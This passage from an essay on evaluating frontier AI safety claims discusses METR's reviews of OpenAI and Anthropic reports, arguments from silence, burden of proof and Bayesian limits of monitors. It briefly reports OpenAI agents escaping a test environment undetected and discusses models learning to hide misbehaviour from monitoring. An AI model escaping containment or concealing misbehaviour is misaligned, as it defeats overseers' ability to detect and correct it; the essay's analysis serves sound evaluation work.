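METR considered none of these robust, so the test gave no usable result, which is different from a usable result that raises no warning. METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be right, but the long-term trend is weak evidence against a break in the trend, which is one of the main things a monitor should detect.

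METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported some open misbehaviour by the model, because this suggested that OpenAI would detect worse tendencies too. These catches show that the monitoring works in some cases, but nobody knows how many cases it missed. The following month, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and the company did not discover this immediately.

METR (2026) called its assessment of Mythos 5.1 "preliminary", which was a fair description. The evidence came mainly from Anthropic and included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests itself during ten business days of access. If Anthropic used similar methods to elicit the benchmark scores, an error in those methods could affect many of them, so having 212 of them would add less evidence than it seems.

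### Conclusions that the published evidence doesn't support

Company reports often list results without explaining why they indicate safety. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was close to saturation. It did not explain why these scores put o3 below the dangerous level, or what score would have put it above.

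The way a company counts attempts can also change the score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. The score was about 0.72 after it allowed the model several attempts.

A conclusion can be correct even if the published evidence for it is poor. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which treats a missing measurement as the absence of a warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

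METR agreed with the conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. This is also an argument from silence, which is reasonable if such a success would probably have become public, but weaker if a company would have kept it secret.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misalignment into numbered claims and lists limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits them with disclosing alarming information that Anthropic could have kept private.

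In the same report, Anthropic estimated that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Benzinga (2026), the company lowered its confidence in that estimate because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. A developer should lower its confidence in this way when a monitor becomes less informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November, writing in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. A report should address both whether the risk is low and whether an alarm fired, because these are separate questions.

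### Who has to show what

Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who work on AI policy, argue that developers should have to provide affirmative evidence of safety. These positions are compatible, because developers can be responsible for providing that evidence even when the danger is unlikely.

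Righetti's position is most convincing when the test is easy. Suppose an easy test has a miss rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 60%, because many harmless models pass it too. If a model fails this test, a 20% prior probability that it is dangerous falls to 1.2%. If a hard test has a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, failing it lowers the same prior only to 9.2%. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and evaluators have to rely on failures at hard ones. Failure was therefore stronger evidence of safety for older, weaker models than it is for the most capable models now.

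Putting the burden of proof on developers is practical because they control the weights and know how they trained the model, so they can build positive controls that outsiders can't. If outsiders had to prove danger, a developer could benefit from not looking hard for it. But a heavy burden of proof can delay useful models that are safe, and small developers may not be able to afford the tests.

It makes sense for the burden of proof to grow with the possible harm. For severe or irreversible harm, the developer should have to show that its monitors would have fired. For minor harm that the developer can quickly undo, a plain test result and a promise to watch for problems may be enough.

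Even a developer that accepts the burden may present a one-sided case. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators read the safety case alongside a "risk case", in which independent experts set out how the system could fail. The idea goes back to Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. He proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases so that assessors would concentrate on possible failures. For an AI model, the experts could look for abilities that the developer's monitors would miss.

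### Whether distrust of silence makes safety impossible to show

A developer might object that no result would ever satisfy an evaluator who distrusts the absence of a warning. Such an evaluator would conclude that the model is dangerous if the monitor fired, and would still suspect that the monitor could have missed a dangerous capability if it didn't.

An evaluator who gave silence no weight would be making a mistake, because if an alarm is evidence, silence must be too. In the two-monitor example, silence from a third monitor with the same error rates as the network measurement, and weaknesses unrelated to those of the first two, would lower the probability from 3.8% to 1.2%. The evaluator should say in advance what evidence would be enough, just as a developer should say what score would count as a warning.

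In its comments on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. This is consistent, though it may seem to support the objection, as long as visible misbehaviour makes METR less worried about hiding. Suppose monitoring finds no misbehaviour in 10% of honest models and 50% of models that have learned to hide it. A clean record then raises a 2% probability of hiding to 9.3%. If better training later made clean records common among honest models, the same record would be much less worrying.

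The objection is partly right about the most extreme harms. To lower a 20% prior to 0.01% through silence alone, an evaluator would need seven monitors like the network measurement, all with unrelated weaknesses, and nobody is likely to have that many for one ability. Evaluators can reach very low probabilities for a model that is far too weak to be dangerous, because their prior will be low and the model will fail even easy tests. For a model close to the dangerous level, silence probably can't provide enough assurance.

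The developer then needs a different argument. It can assume the model has the ability and show that its safeguards would prevent the harm, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. Red teams can test the safeguards by trying to get past them. A red team that fails may have missed a way through, so the evaluator has to ask how often that would happen. But the developer no longer has to prove that the ability is absent, and it can often strengthen a safeguard that turns out to be weak.
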